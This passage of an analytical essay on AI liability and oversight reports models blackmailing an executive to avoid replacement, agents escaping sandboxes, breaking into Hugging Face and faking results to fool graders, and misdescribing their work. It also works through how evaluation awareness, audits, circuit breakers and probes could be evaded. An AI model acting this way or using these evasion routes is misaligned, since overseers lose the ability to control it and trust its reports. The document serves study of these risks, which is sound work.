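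American law doesn't currently allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. The punitive damages against Tesla are less than five times its share of the compensation, and three states want the court to reduce them. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

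The size of the award also depends on how often near misses lead to lawsuits. An award of $2 billion would be right if every such system caused a small accident first. If only one in ten did, a $2 billion award would create an expected penalty of just $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion for the same deterrence. The developer with $1 billion in assets couldn't pay either sum, so Weil also wants insurance requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities.

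Trout raises four objections. The proposal has no precedent and may violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms linked to catastrophic risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate those risks inconsistently. Finally, the signal to companies would be so unclear that they might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

The third objection is especially serious because experts disagree widely about misalignment. One witness might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, while another might consider the idea speculative and refuse to give a number. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury that relies on a bad estimate may bankrupt a company, while a regulator can correct its estimate the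 following year.

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, in exchange for protection against disaster claims. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a survey designed to reward honest answers. Because developers would pay the fee in advance, like a tax, it could deter them from risking even human extinction, after which nobody could sue. But the size of the fee would depend on the same disputed estimates.

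Weil concedes a more basic weakness: the threat of punitive damages does little if companies expect few warning shots (small accidents that reveal a larger danger). Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would base punitive damages mainly on small harms whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely, but a court would need to understand the system well to identify those harms.

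### The reach of liability

Liability should work best against harms like the crash in Key Largo. Investigators could establish what happened, the victims suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the manufacturer could pay. Many accidents with cars, medical devices and industrial robots are similar. Strict liability also spares victims from having to prove whether the system made a mistake or pursued an unintended goal.

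Companies often go unpunished for the small losses they cause because suing isn't worth the trouble. Group lawsuits can help when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, but they are less useful when an agent makes a different mistake for each user.

Some harms have no suitable defendant. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. A court might hold OpenAI liable, but not Meta, even though Meta's decision helped cause the harm.

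When a harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, liability can work only if it applies beforehand, through compulsory insurance, fees, or penalties for near misses. All three require someone to estimate the risk before the disaster, which is hardest for dangers that give no warning.

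## Do the failures of 2025 and 2026 look like errors or like goals?

An insurer or regulator estimating the risk of an AI disaster needs some idea of how AI systems fail. If their failures are erratic, small accidents will be common and people can learn a lot from them. But if a system steadily pursues a goal nobody intended, people may learn much less from a record without accidents.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average:

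error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct payment on an invoice is €8,400. One agent pays €9,100 every time, so its bias is €700 and its variance is zero. Another pays €9,100 half the time and €7,700 the other half, so its average payment is correct and all of its error is variance. Both agents have the same average squared error (700² = 490,000), but an engineer would look for a wrong rule in the first and a source of randomness in the second.

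Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The agent that always pays €9,100 scores 0, and the one that alternates scores 1. Hägele and colleagues associate high bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective. They call a system with high variance a "hot mess", whose failures would resemble industrial accidents.

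The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

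The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so this might only mean that models answer hard questions erratically. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error from variance stayed level or rose (this trend was noisy). The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models bigger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right target before they learned to approach it steadily.

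Averaging several attempts helped, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging 16 attempts cuts variance to about a sixteenth but leaves bias unchanged. However, averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently and without pursuing any stable goal. This is the closest the error account comes to a general law of AI failure, but applying it to misalignment raises two problems.

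The researchers themselves describe one limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking more important. An invoice agent that edits purchase orders to raise its score has this kind of bias.

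The other problem is that the measure can make rare, deliberate sabotage look like noise. Suppose an agent sabotages one run in ten and works honestly in the other nine. If sabotage counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent's error-incoherence is 0.9, which makes it look like a hot mess even if every act of sabotage is competent and serves the same end. In general, an agent that sabotages a share *p* of its runs scores 1 − *p*, so rarer sabotage gets a higher score. Someone has to examine what happens within a run to tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a plan.

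### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments it published in June 2025. In the best-known one, a model managed email for an invented company, with instructions to promote American industry but none to threaten anyone. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed the executive. Telling the models not to blackmail reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

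A 96% rate gives an error-incoherence of 0.04, so the models were consistent. The usual objection is that the scenario produced this consistency. The researchers put the threat and the means of blackmail close together in a few emails, and they deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* describes the models as "nudged" toward bad behaviour. Archer and Suhendra argue that models simply extend plots, and if so, blackmail was the obvious way to continue this one.

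Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, which partly tested whether the models were playing along with a scenario they recognised as fictional. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. If it had been playing along, we would expect more blackmail when it concluded it was being tested. But Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

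The objection is right about the rates. Nobody should expect 96% of office email agents to resort to blackmail, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the experiment shows that a model can choose a harmful means to an end without anyone suggesting it. It leaves open whether a model would do so in a situation that wasn't designed to elicit that choice.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

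A year later, agents did it during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave them a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models were capable of.

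Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't use the flaw they are given to break into roughly 30–40% of the programs. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises.

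The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file on 12 May left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note was in an internal service for installing software, which many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity.

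On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, wiped the message board in the process, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet.

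METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents got into the company's servers and went on to copy private code and some internal data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible.

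By the time OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed them publicly the next day. The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruders altered its public models.

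The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a further check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they broke into another company largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

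### Reward hacking and persistence

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Training had encouraged the reward hacking. Developers asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the testing setup to get the original, copied it and earned a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no such function. The agent took control of the underlying computer to change the time, and this also earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Nobody had decided to teach the agents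 to break out of their environments, but they were scored on results regardless of method.

Agents persisted most on the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the 898 in the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the message board.

*The Hot Mess of AI* found that longer reasoning makes models more erratic, but here it also brought more agents to the same forbidden place. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, so the paper's measure would count the attack almost entirely as variance. Yet those agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and kept at it for days.

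The agents also recognised that they were breaking the rules. The task instructions said to use only the specified flaw. METR read the models' written reasoning, in which one agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By Shah and colleagues' test, which depends on whether the system knows it is doing unintended harm, much of this was misalignment.

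A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulation. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents' aims were more complicated than maximising their own scores. METR describes agents that agreed to risky experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then treated another agent's "GO" message, posted with a six-minute deadline, as permission. People who see the failures as errors can fairly cite this as overtrust between machines.

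Many other failures were simple incompetence, such as when agents blocked each other's work or confidently predicted events that did not happen. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, mostly small tests of a method for deceiving the automated grader. Both investigations found little sign that agents tried to hide from people at OpenAI. The agents usually reasoned explicitly about how to cheat, which made the cheating easier to investigate and is hard to reconcile with careful long-term deception.

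METR's evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood examined only a few days in July. OpenAI chose the dates, which excluded the training in May and the later attack on its own cluster. It could also redact confidential information. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol overlooked a large amount of data at one point and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was misleading the investigators.

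OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's records also support the main events, but the finer counts depend on Sol's judgment. For example, Sol classified 97 of 100 agents as interested in information about the grader or access to it, and METR had no time to check those labels closely.

### The negligence reading

Many commentators think the important failures were OpenAI's. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Klonick argues that OpenAI presented a control failure as a demonstration of its models' capabilities, and that this framing leads lawmakers to regulate an overpowering machine instead of a careless company.

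Klonick quotes two security experts, Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, who described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research, who argued that a company whose model escapes its sandbox has built the sandbox wrong. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

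Newport explains the incident without attributing goals to the model. A language model only produces text. A separate program, called a harness, prompts it for a plan and then carries the plan out. Models often produce odd plans, and this one produced an odd but rational way to get the answers. ExploitGym has no human in the loop, so nobody could reject the plan. Newport also cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible breakaway hacking incident while it was racing to catch up with Anthropic.

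Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to talk of "rogue" models because it draws attention away from the company. Combs writes in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Gebru had expected someone to go to prison. If a person had broken into Hugging Face with a script that got out of hand, the discussion would have focused on that person rather than on the script's character.

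Reports in August strengthened the case these critics had made in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company already had a system that monitors models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

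The August reports fit the idea of an open door less well. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI closed one way out, they found another. Woodward's description doesn't fit well either, since the instructions ruled out what the agents did. Newport's account explains how an odd plan starts better than it explains how hundreds of agents stuck with it for days after noticing that it was forbidden.

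### Klonick's unglamorous agenda

Klonick proposes an "unglamorous agenda" with four parts. AI companies would have to report incidents. Independent auditors would examine how they contain and test their models. Liability rules would cover harm to third parties such as Hugging Face. Companies would also have to meet security standards when they test their own models for dangerous abilities. Someone who believes that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners can support all of this without believing that models are about to go rogue.

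Klonick contrasts this with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the day after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick considers a kill switch the wrong remedy because it addresses the problem in OpenAI's story, a machine that is too powerful. It would not fix disabled safeguards, a faulty sandbox or the lack of outside oversight.

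The timeline mostly supports Klonick here. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time. It didn't because the people who saw the early signs did not understand their significance, and the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. An auditor who had asked in June why agents were leaving notes for each other might have prevented the attack.

However, the bill also requires incident reports, so the two proposals overlap. Once a company detects an attack, a reliable way to shut down thousands of agents at once would be valuable whatever their motives. OpenAI took several days to shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack.

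Klonick's agenda also leaves out changes to training, which are on OpenAI's own list of remedies. The company is changing how it trains models so that they earn rewards for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. Better security and audits would have kept the agents contained, but training would still have rewarded them for looking for a way out.

### Replies from people who worry about misalignment

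In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the phrase "didn't go rogue". He is responding to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who had said that the models did not develop their own agenda. Häggström accepts this as a description of events, but it is also true of the paperclip maximizer, which destroys the world while faithfully pursuing the objective someone gave it. The phrase is not reassuring if it also covers that case.

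This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an AI without malice isn't dangerous. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents were close to being paperclip maximizers. They had a narrow aim, and many were shut down before they finished. How far they would have gone is unknown, and METR had agreed not to investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and do not fully control them. The attack demonstrated both. OpenAI left its models unattended for days, and the models broke into another company because training had made them go to great lengths to achieve objectives. Newton has little patience with arguments about whether software can have intentions, since a company whose data is being stolen won't care.

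In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander rejects the claim that the AI was just doing what it was told, because ExploitGym asked for a particular method. He says the AI was doing what its training had given it an incentive to do, "which is the whole problem". Companies have a much harder time correcting a habit built up by thousands of rewards than correcting an instruction, especially if they don't know which rewards were responsible.

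Alexander also argues that the small amount of damage is not reassuring. In his analogy, when doctors warn a patient of cancer and the first symptom is a mild cough, the cough shows that the danger is real even though the symptom is mild. The analogy holds only if the danger grows, which is the point in dispute. There is some support for this, since OpenAI found that its models' reward hacks had become more complex as the models became more capable.

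Alexander's post cautions his own side by citing Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the incident can't show that alignment training fails. METR later reported that the research model was neither built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour nor trained simply to comply with every request. But OpenAI redacted some details of its training, so Shlegeris's caution still applies to that model. It applies less to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, although Sol accounted for only a small part of the attack.

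### A weak fence and a determined agent

The negligence and misalignment readings are compatible, because the first explains why the agents were able to get out and the second explains why they tried. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff, includes both. It treats the escape as a classic containment failure and also describes an unsupervised agent pursuing a narrow goal by means nobody asked for.

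Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American that the agent was rogue in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that it had not developed malicious goals of its own. Most of the commentators could probably accept this distinction.

The incident was also a goal-directed failure, which OpenAI showed by accident. As with the invoice agent, the test is what happens after someone closes a loophole. OpenAI closed the agents' route to the internet in early July, and within days the agents had opened another.

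The agents' behavior was goal-directed, but the goals were not necessarily lasting or their own. They acted as if they wanted to pass a test, and they picked up other aims from one another. This was more than a simple mechanical response but less than a conspiracy. The closest human case may be an office where everyone knows the sales figures are being fudged and nobody wants to be the one who stops.

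Negligence and misalignment also make each other worse. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This is strong evidence for the negligence explanation, since the company could have had most of that protection by keeping them in place, though the test would then have measured something different.

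But if one agent in a hundred tries to break out, a company running 20,000 agents will face about 200 attempts. A hundredfold reduction leaves two, and one success may be enough for all the agents if they can share what they find. Strong containment matters more when many agents try to break out, and reducing their inclination to try becomes more important if the containment has flaws that nobody knows about.

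### What each account predicts

If carelessness is the main problem, future incidents should cluster in tests where companies have turned safeguards off or included impossible tasks. Incidents should become rarer as companies isolate and monitor their tests, even as models become more capable. An agent that meets a solid barrier should usually give up. Hägele and colleagues would also expect failures on long tasks to vary from run to run, so that repeating a task mostly produces different mistakes.

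If training is producing agents that pursue unintended outcomes, agents that are blocked from one route should try another, and more capable models should find cheats that are harder to recognise. Incidents should also start to appear in ordinary use with the safeguards on, and agents that now try to fool automated graders should eventually try to fool people.

The evidence so far is mixed. The agents' quick return in July fits the second account, and the hundredfold effect of ordinary safeguards fits the first. Häggström notes that Anthropic admitted to three similar incidents, the earliest in April, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. That could mean the whole industry tests its models carelessly or trains them in a way that rewards breaking out.

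OpenAI's changes will provide a better test. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it uses tools in training or evaluating a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is training models to stop when a task is broken. Researchers could give successive models impossible tasks in a properly isolated sandbox, with an easy way to report that the task can't be done. If nearly all the agents report it, and keep doing so as the models improve, the July incident will look like an engineering fault that OpenAI has fixed. If they report it only when they have reason to think someone is watching, the training will have taught them to stop only when they might be caught.

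## What would the agenda miss if models pursued goals of their own?

An agent that cheats unless someone might catch it would be a problem for most of the overtrust program, because the program's measures rely on assumptions that fit honest mistakes. These assumptions are that errors are independent, that behavior in tests predicts behavior in use, that mistakes are not shaped to please whoever checks them, that good conduct is a reason to grant more autonomy, and that people can repair harm afterwards.

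A model's own goals can be modest or temporary. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a grader.

### Errors are independent

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 0.1%. If the checks share a blind spot, they all miss the same 10%. If a system deliberately makes errors that fall in that blind spot, the checks miss nearly all of them.

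The checks can be identical in those last two cases. Suppose the invoice company's checks can't detect a false invoice that agrees with the purchase order, the delivery record and the payment history. When the agent makes honest mistakes, perhaps one in ten happens to match all three records. An agent trying to get a false invoice paid would make the records match every time. The company could not see this in its own figures. If it had planted 100 ordinary errors and its checks had caught 90, that result would apply only to ordinary errors.

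An agent may be able to get past the checks without knowing where the blind spot is. Suppose the three checks are independent, so that any one way of disguising a false invoice has a 0.1% chance of passing all of them. An agent that can try 1,000 different disguises has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of finding at least one that works. It would need to do this without raising an alarm, for instance by experimenting on a copy of the checking software.

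The company can make this harder by choosing some checks at random. If the clerk thoroughly investigates a random 3% of payments and always recognises a false one, an agent that makes 100 false payments has a 95% chance of being caught, however well it knows the rules. But an agent that makes only one false payment has a 97% chance of getting away with it, so random audits give little protection against a single large theft.

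Errors can be correlated across companies too. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they could fail at the same time, whereas human clerks make their mistakes at different times. An insurer that pools the risk across these companies could receive all the claims in the same week.

### Tests predict use

The rule that *n* error-free payments put the error rate below about 3/*n* works only if later payments resemble those in the trial. An agent with goals of its own could behave differently after the trial, even on identical invoices, because nobody was reviewing its payments.

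AI developers now measure how often their models recognise tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a published report on the model and its testing), Anthropic describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized". Testers therefore can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show when it has noticed a test.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to find cases where the model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. A critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the method and the latest results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated test of behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's belief that it is being tested to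 a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

These numbers are less informative than they look because, as cheema complains, Anthropic says very little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that notices a test might abandon a plan to cheat, or it might just point out that the company in the scenario seems invented. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude may point this out but should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. So the 43% is a good reason to doubt that the model would have behaved the same way outside a test, but it isn't a rate of misconduct.

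A small experiment did measure a change in behaviour in Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, at 57% without the sentence and 53% with it.

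Anyone who tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its cheating on this task almost fivefold. Even 30,000 runs would have made that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence may work partly as an instruction. A model told that someone is measuring its behaviour could infer that cheating is unwelcome, much as it would if the prompt asked it not to cheat. Researchers could compare the added sentence with a direct request not to cheat to see whether being watched has an effect of its own. The 34% also may not apply to ordinary work, because the honeypot was artificial and the model may have suspected a test anyway. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a normal coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

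*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the older Mythos Preview, is more favorable to skeptics. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany the belief that it is being tested. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but its levels of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If it had been hiding large ambitions because it thought it was being tested, those three behaviors should have increased more.

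This result is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression was thorough. It also covers only one model, and later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The invoice company can at least run its trial on real invoices, so the agent has no fake scenario to recognise. But the company may still reveal which payments a clerk will review, for example by telling the agent that payments below $1,000 now go straight to the bank. It could instead keep this threshold secret and continue to review a few small payments at random.

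### Mistakes are not shaped to please the checker

A clerk benefits because ordinary errors come in all kinds, including glaring ones. Training can remove this advantage, because developers train models partly on approval from people, or from other models that stand in for them, and output that looks right gets approved.

Suppose an agent in training prepares 100 payments, of which 70 are correct, 20 are obviously wrong and 10 are subtly wrong. A reviewer approves all the correct payments and eight of the subtly wrong ones, and rejects the rest. The developers then train the agent to produce payments like the 78 approved ones, eight of which are wrong.

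If the agent learns to reproduce that mixture, its error rate falls from 30% to about 10%. But the remaining errors are all subtle, so the reviewer's catch rate falls from 73% (22 of 30) to 20%. In every 100 payments, about eight wrong ones still get past the reviewer, as many as before the training.

Further rounds would help slowly, because the reviewer still rejects one in five subtle errors. They wouldn't help at all if the reviewer also rejected one in five correct payments, perhaps because those more often come with awkward questions about missing paperwork.

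Training in this example removes the errors that the reviewer can see and keeps most of the others, even though the agent has no goal of deceiving anyone. A model that has also learned what a particular reviewer overlooks could be much better at getting wrong answers approved.

While running Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots, peralice nearly missed some of its cheating. The model cheated in only about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. When peralice looked at the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. But Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. A clerk with two minutes per item would probably have believed the explanations.

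The same training could distort an agent's stated confidence, which the Princeton researchers use to measure predictability. If reviewers approve confident answers more readily, an agent can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Checkers can get around this if they have evidence other than what the model writes for them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers built probes, small programs that look for this signal in a model's internal activity while it works. An honest mistake shouldn't produce the signal, so a probe could help tell a misread reminder from an edited purchase order even when both lead to the same payment.

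Training on a probe has the same problem as training on approval, though. If developers reward an agent for output that passes the probe, the cheating that survives training will tend to be the kind the probe can't detect. A probe is likely to stay accurate for longer if developers use it only to investigate and keep it out of the reward.

### Good conduct earns autonomy

Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well while people test it in order to behave differently later. Such a system would pass a probationary period as easily as an honest one. How much the company can learn from a clean record depends on how often a deceptive system would give itself away:

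odds of deception after the record = odds before × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

where *s* is the chance that a deceptive agent reveals itself on any one payment and *n* is the number of payments. For simplicity, the formula assumes that an honest agent never does anything suspicious.

Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is deceptive. If a deceptive agent would slip up once in 10,000 payments on average, 30,000 clean payments reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,000. If it would never slip up, then (1 − *s*)ⁿ = 1, and the chance stays at 1% however long the company waits. Meanwhile, under the schedule for extending autonomy, the company has stopped reviewing invoices below $10,000.

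So a good record is useful evidence only against clumsy deception. This is a problem because people stop checking models that seem competent. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, excerpted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, observes that people can productively give more capable models greater autonomy, which creates a "natural incentive" to oversee them less closely. More capable models also tend to choose methods that ordinary users find less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder.

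According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but people give it access to a hundred times as much, the expected harm is ten times greater.

It is less clear that a deceptively aligned system is realistic. It would need to tell tests from real use, keep its plan out of anything people read, pursue a goal that outlasts its current task, and do all this consistently over thousands of runs. There is now good evidence that models recognise tests, and growing evidence that they can reason without writing their reasoning down. The evidence for lasting goals is much weaker. OpenAI's agents usually wrote openly about how they meant to cheat and picked up aims from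 one another. Hägele and colleagues' finding that failures on long tasks vary from run to run is also evidence against a steady hidden plan, although rare sabotage would look like noise on their measure.

In its August report, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this judgment on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each of these grounds alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

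Combining four moderate grounds into one strong conclusion is reasonable, but, as with three checks on an invoice, it works best if the grounds can't all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them would weaken at least two of the grounds, since such a model would produce both the good conduct seen in earlier models and a good alignment assessment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

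Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating for Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he also describes Anthropic's decisions about whether a slightly better model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes". A skeptic can fairly say that even people who worry about misalignment don't think today's models are waiting for a chance to pursue goals of their own. Someone who does worry can reply that the rating would be the same if the models were doing so and hiding it well.

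### Harm is limited and people can repair it

An agent's unintentional errors could affect any payment, so a company can plan for the average loss. An agent that causes losses deliberately could wait until it can cause the largest one. If invoices average $500 but the agent has access to an account holding $2 million, the company has to plan for a loss 4,000 times as large. The rule for skipping review is badly wrong if the agent can pick the payment, because it uses the average loss.

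Circuit breakers have a similar weakness. If the limit is €50,000 an hour, an agent that works around obstacles could send €49,000 an hour and drain almost €2 million in a 40-hour week without tripping the breaker. The limit would still help somewhat, because a theft that takes a week gives an auditor time to notice.

Recovery depends on backups and records that survive the failure. Ordinary errors seldom destroy both a database and its backup unless the two are badly set up. But restoring a backup would undo whatever a goal-directed system had achieved, so the system would have a reason to tamper with any backup it could access.

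Liability also applies after the harm is done, when the firm may be unable to pay. If a system behaved perfectly until it had enough access to cause harm, there would be no earlier near misses to penalise.

In its August report, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment were known, or if it were hidden but appeared only in certain situations. For hidden misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". Its reassurance about this last kind therefore rests mainly on its judgment that such misalignment is absent, and that judgment is only as reliable as Anthropic's ability to detect deception.

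### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can detect deception by AI systems. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on during development and throughout deployment. They reject the idea that a deceptive system would be clever enough to defeat every attempt to expose it, and they give three reasons to expect defenders to keep up.

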